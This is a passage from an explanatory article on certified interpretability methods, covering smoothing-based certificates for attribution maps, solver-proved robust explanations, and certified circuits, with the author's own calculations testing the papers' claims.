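where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. By the theorem behind the floor function of Levine and colleagues, a perturbation of length ε can lower Φ⁻¹ of the share by at most ε/σ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half, and the pixel keeps its majority mark. The default settings are σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give R = 0.10.

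On the four-pixel image with K = 50%, the third pixel is in the top two in every noisy copy and the fourth never is. With noise of 0.1, the first pixel is in the top two in 53% of the copies and the second in the other 47%. The method certifies the third pixel as important and the fourth as unimportant, and abstains on the first two (own calculation). The certificate of Levine and colleagues also guarantees that one of the top two pixels stays in the top two, but doesn't identify which one.

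As with Sparsified SmoothGrad, the marks don't record the size of the scores, so the certificate needs no attribution ceiling. Anani and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by overlaying certified maps for several values of K, from 50% to 5%.

### Testing 50,176 pixels at once

An ImageNet photograph has 50,176 pixels. If each test had an error rate of 0.1%, about 50 pixels could get a false certificate. The sampling procedure, which Fischer, Baader and Vechev developed for image segmentation, therefore corrects for multiple tests. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This gives 99.9% confidence that all the certificates on a map are correct.

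The correction is not very demanding. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel needs the same mark in at least 96 copies with the correction and 89 without it (own calculation).

The number of copies limits how high τ can be. At τ = 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every attribution method, and Anani and colleagues conclude that this setting needs more copies. With 100 copies, no pixel can be certified at that threshold, however stable it is. If a pixel's true share is exactly 95%, there is still a 0.6% chance that all 100 copies agree, which is more than the permitted error even for a single test. With the correction, certifying a pixel requires at least 346 copies (own calculation).

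### Twelve attribution methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The classifiers were three ResNets of different sizes, VGG-11 and a vision transformer. They left out two methods for the transformer because these are hard to adapt to it.

At an attack budget of 0.10, the certified share of individual input pixels was close to zero for plain gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods. This budget lets an attacker change only about 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness level, if the values run from 0 to 1 (own calculation). Wang and Kong had tried to certify the integrated gradients attribution as a whole.

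RISE, which averages the model's output over randomly masked images, had the highest certified share. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers, came second. For most methods the share fell as the radius grew from 0.10 to 0.17 and 0.22. At a fixed τ, a larger radius requires proportionally more noise, and more noise makes the results differ more across the copies.

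All methods did better when they scored the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the result to image size. These maps are much coarser, with only 14 × 14 positions in the vision transformer's last layer.

### Two kinds of empty map

If the method abstains on every pixel, the map is correct but excludes nothing. This is the pixel-level version of a trivial bound, and it is easy to detect because the certified share of pixels is zero.

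The certified share can also be high on a map that carries no information, because certificates of unimportance are easy to get when K is small. Suppose an attribution ranks the pixels at random in every noisy copy. With K = 5%, each pixel is then unimportant in 95% of the copies, well above a threshold of τ = 0.75. The table shows how many pixels of such a random attribution would get a certificate at this threshold (own calculation).

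| K | Certified as unimportant, 100 copies | Certified as unimportant, unlimited copies | Certified as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none | none |
| 30% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 2% | all | none |
| 5% | 44% | all | none |

More copies make the problem worse here. The share of pixels certified as important is a better measure for small K, since a random ranking scores zero on it. Anani and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of certificate by shade in their figures.

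A fixed pattern can score well even on that measure. For plain gradients at the last layer of ResNet-18, the certified share was among the highest, but the maps showed nearly the same grid for every photograph. In some tests with K = 50%, the certified map marked every pixel as unimportant. That should be impossible if each copy marks half of the pixels as important, because at most two thirds of the pixels could then be unimportant in more than 75% of the copies (own calculation). The program probably marked far fewer than half of the pixels as important because many had identical scores.

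Anani and colleagues use two other measures that help detect such maps. One places four photographs of different classes in a grid and asks for an explanation of one class. The score is the share of certified important pixels that lie in the photograph of that class, so chance is 25%. The grid-like gradient maps scored about 25%. But the score doesn't depend on how many pixels are certified as important. On some networks, plain and integrated gradients had the best scores at the input layer, although hardly any of their pixels were certified. If no pixel is certified as important, the score is zero divided by zero.

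The other measure is how far the model's confidence falls when the certified important pixels are deleted. The grid-like maps did well on it, apparently because deleting a grid of pixels damages any image. An informative map therefore needs many pixels certified as important, most of them in the right place, and a loss of confidence when they are deleted. RISE and LRP had the best balance of the three.

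### Features that are provably enough

Another family of guarantees uses solvers instead of noise. A robust explanation is a set of features with a proof that the label can't change while those features stay fixed, even if every other feature changes by up to ε. This resembles the stability that Xue and colleagues certify, but the other features can take any value in a continuous range, and the guarantee applies to the original model.

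The set of all features always qualifies as a robust explanation, because fixing every feature leaves nothing to change. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call it a "trivially robust explanation". The empty set also qualifies if no perturbation within the budget ε changes the label, but it doesn't single out any part of the image. How informative an explanation is therefore depends as much on the choice of ε as on the solver.

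The basic algorithm starts with all features fixed and goes through them one by one. For each feature, it asks a solver whether the label is still safe if this feature may vary together with all those already released. There are three possible answers:

- The solver proves that the label is safe, and the algorithm releases the feature.
- The solver finds a counterexample, and the feature stays in the explanation.
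- The solver runs out of time, and the feature also stays in the explanation.

Suppose ε = 0.25 for the four-pixel image and no pixel can go below 0. If only the first two pixels vary, the score can fall no lower than 1.08, which is still "cat". If the third or fourth pixel varies as well, the score can fall below 1. The last two pixels are therefore a robust explanation, and neither can be dropped. But the first pixel alone is also a robust explanation, since the score can't fall below 1.53 while that pixel is fixed (own calculation). The explanation the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it visits the pixels, and may leave out those that contribute most to the score.

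The solver computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over its rivals. If the bound is positive, the label is guaranteed not to change. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off, and computes a tighter bound for each. The number of cases can double with every ReLU it splits, so the solver often runs out of time on large networks.

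### Large sets and slow proofs

De Palma and colleagues speed up the search with an algorithm called FaVeX, which tests many features together before testing them one by one, reuses earlier case distinctions, and starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising point of the previous one. On small networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than the better of two existing strategies. The table gives its average results for handwritten digits (784 pixels) and CIFAR-10 photographs (1,024 pixels).

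| Images | ReLUs in the network | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20 | 0.1 | 71 (9%) | 21 seconds |
| Digits | 100 | 0.2 | 83 (11%) | 48 seconds |
| Digits | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 248 (32%) | 45 minutes |
| Digits | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 (58%) | 4.0 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | about 25,000 | 8/255 | 461 (45%) | 2.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 | 16/255 | 731 (71%) | 7.1 hours |

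The budgets differ, so network size is not the only reason the sets grow. The figures for the largest network come from just three images per dataset.

In the last four rows, the solver found no counterexample, so every pixel in these explanations was kept only because the solver ran out of time. The true minimal sets may be much smaller, which makes these results loose. They are also close to trivial because the explanations include 71% of the image.

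De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a different definition, in which the algorithm labels a pixel "unknown" when the solver runs out of time on it. The algorithm then lets that pixel vary in all later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For digits and the largest network, the explanation has 457 pixels, of which 207 have a counterexample and 249 are unknown. The time falls from 4 hours to 74 minutes. For CIFAR-10, 467 of 733 pixels have a counterexample.

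This separates pixels with evidence from pixels without it, which a single set can't do. But the evidence is limited, because a counterexample shows only that a pixel can't vary together with all the unknown pixels. The pixel might still be unnecessary if the unknown pixels stay fixed, as they do in the proved explanation.

An explanation's size also depends on the search order. For the largest network on digits, four orders gave explanations of 429 to 552 pixels. A large explanation is therefore poor evidence that the network needs that many pixels.

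### Circuits that survive changes to the data

A circuit is a part of a network, such as a set of neurons or connections, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. A typical method finds the circuit for "crocodile" by running the network on a set of crocodile photographs and keeping the components that matter most for them. A slightly different set of photographs can give a different circuit.

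*Certified Circuits* applies the voting rule for pixels to circuit components. It runs the discovery method on 1,000 random subsamples of the data, deleting each example with probability p. It certifies a component as included if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and as excluded if it is missing from more than a share τ. It abstains on the remaining components and leaves them out of the circuit.

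The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one example. All r edited examples are missing from a subsample with probability pʳ, and the edits then make no difference. A component's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which cover a single edit. The table compares their circuits with the circuits that the same discovery methods find without certification. Size is the share of components in the circuit, and accuracy is the share of correct answers when only the circuit is active.

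| Network and task | Edits covered | Ordinary circuit: size, accuracy | Certified circuit: size, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 1 | 70%, 83% | 34%, 95% |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 1 | 40%, 60% | 34%, 94% |
| GPT-2 Small, who receives an object | 9 | 30%, 100% | 13%, 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, same task with longer prompts | 42 | 20%, 100% | 12.5%, 100% |
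| GPT-2 Small, which year comes next | 50 | 4%, 100% | 1%, 100% |

Abstention is useful here because it removes components that only some of the examples support. In the circuit for "digital watch", the neurons on which the method abstained responded mostly to hands and wrists. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 subsamples gave less accurate circuits, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond any gain from averaging. On a vision transformer, however, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

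The accuracies for ResNet-101 need some caution. The full network gets 78% on ImageNet and 7% on the difficult photographs, far less than its own circuits. But each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Part of the circuits' advantage may come from a bias toward their own class. The ImageNet test also reuses the photographs that the method used to find the circuits.

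Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged under the permitted edits, but their proof guarantees only that a certified neuron still appears in a majority of the circuits. Suppose the discovery method includes a neuron whenever a subsample contains at least one of six particular photographs. With p = 0.6, the neuron appears in 95.3% of the circuits and is certified. After one of the six photographs is removed, it appears in 92.2%, so the method abstains and the neuron drops out (own calculation). Similarly, pixels can change from certified to abstained within the radius but can't switch to the opposite mark.

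The guarantees for 42 and 50 edits use p = 0.99 with 100 prompts, so a subsample contains one prompt on average, and 37% of the subsamples contain none. To pass the threshold, a component must therefore also appear in the circuit that the discovery method returns for no data. If the program instead redraws empty subsamples, the formula no longer holds, because after 50 replacements altered prompts would appear in 62% of the subsamples, while the formula allows for at most 40% (own calculation).

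The method also abstains more when the dataset is small. With 50 photographs per class, it abstained on 50% to 75% of the components at larger radii, compared with less than 30% with 500. Abstaining on every component would produce an empty circuit, which would be perfectly stable.

GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Anani and colleagues expect the method to work on larger models but have not tested this. Computation should not be the main obstacle. For ResNet-101, they compute each image's score once and reuse it for all subsamples, so a certified circuit takes 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary one.

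### Circuits proved over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a small region around some given images. The guarantee covers what the circuit does, not how it was found. To prove it, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and use a solver to bound the difference between the two outputs.

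The algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the solver can prove that the remaining circuit is still faithful. The table compares this with a version that checks only the three given images.

| Task | Components in the network | Checked on the images: size | Faithful in the whole region | Proved: size | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% of circuits | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
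| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(Hadad and colleagues also give the size of the digit network as 31, but its layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons.)

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, and all of them are faithful throughout the region. Checking the images takes less than half a second, while the proofs take thousands of times longer. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because a check that also tried random or adversarial points in the region would probably catch many of the failures.

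The trivial answer here is the whole network, which is always faithful to itself, and the proved circuits approach it as the region grows. For digits, the average circuit has 14.5 neurons if each pixel may change by 0.005, and 28.75 if it may change by 0.05. For the runway images, the average circuit already needs 7.91 of the 8 filters at a change of 0.01. A loose tolerance makes circuits smaller instead. In one run, the output stayed within the tolerance with every component removed, so the algorithm returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results.

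Hadad and colleagues also have a way to tell whether a large circuit is necessary. They look for blocking sets, which are small groups of components whose removal makes the network unfaithful. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. The size of the smallest selection that does this is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. They computed this bound for 50 images of digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some cases, the circuit they had found matched the bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.
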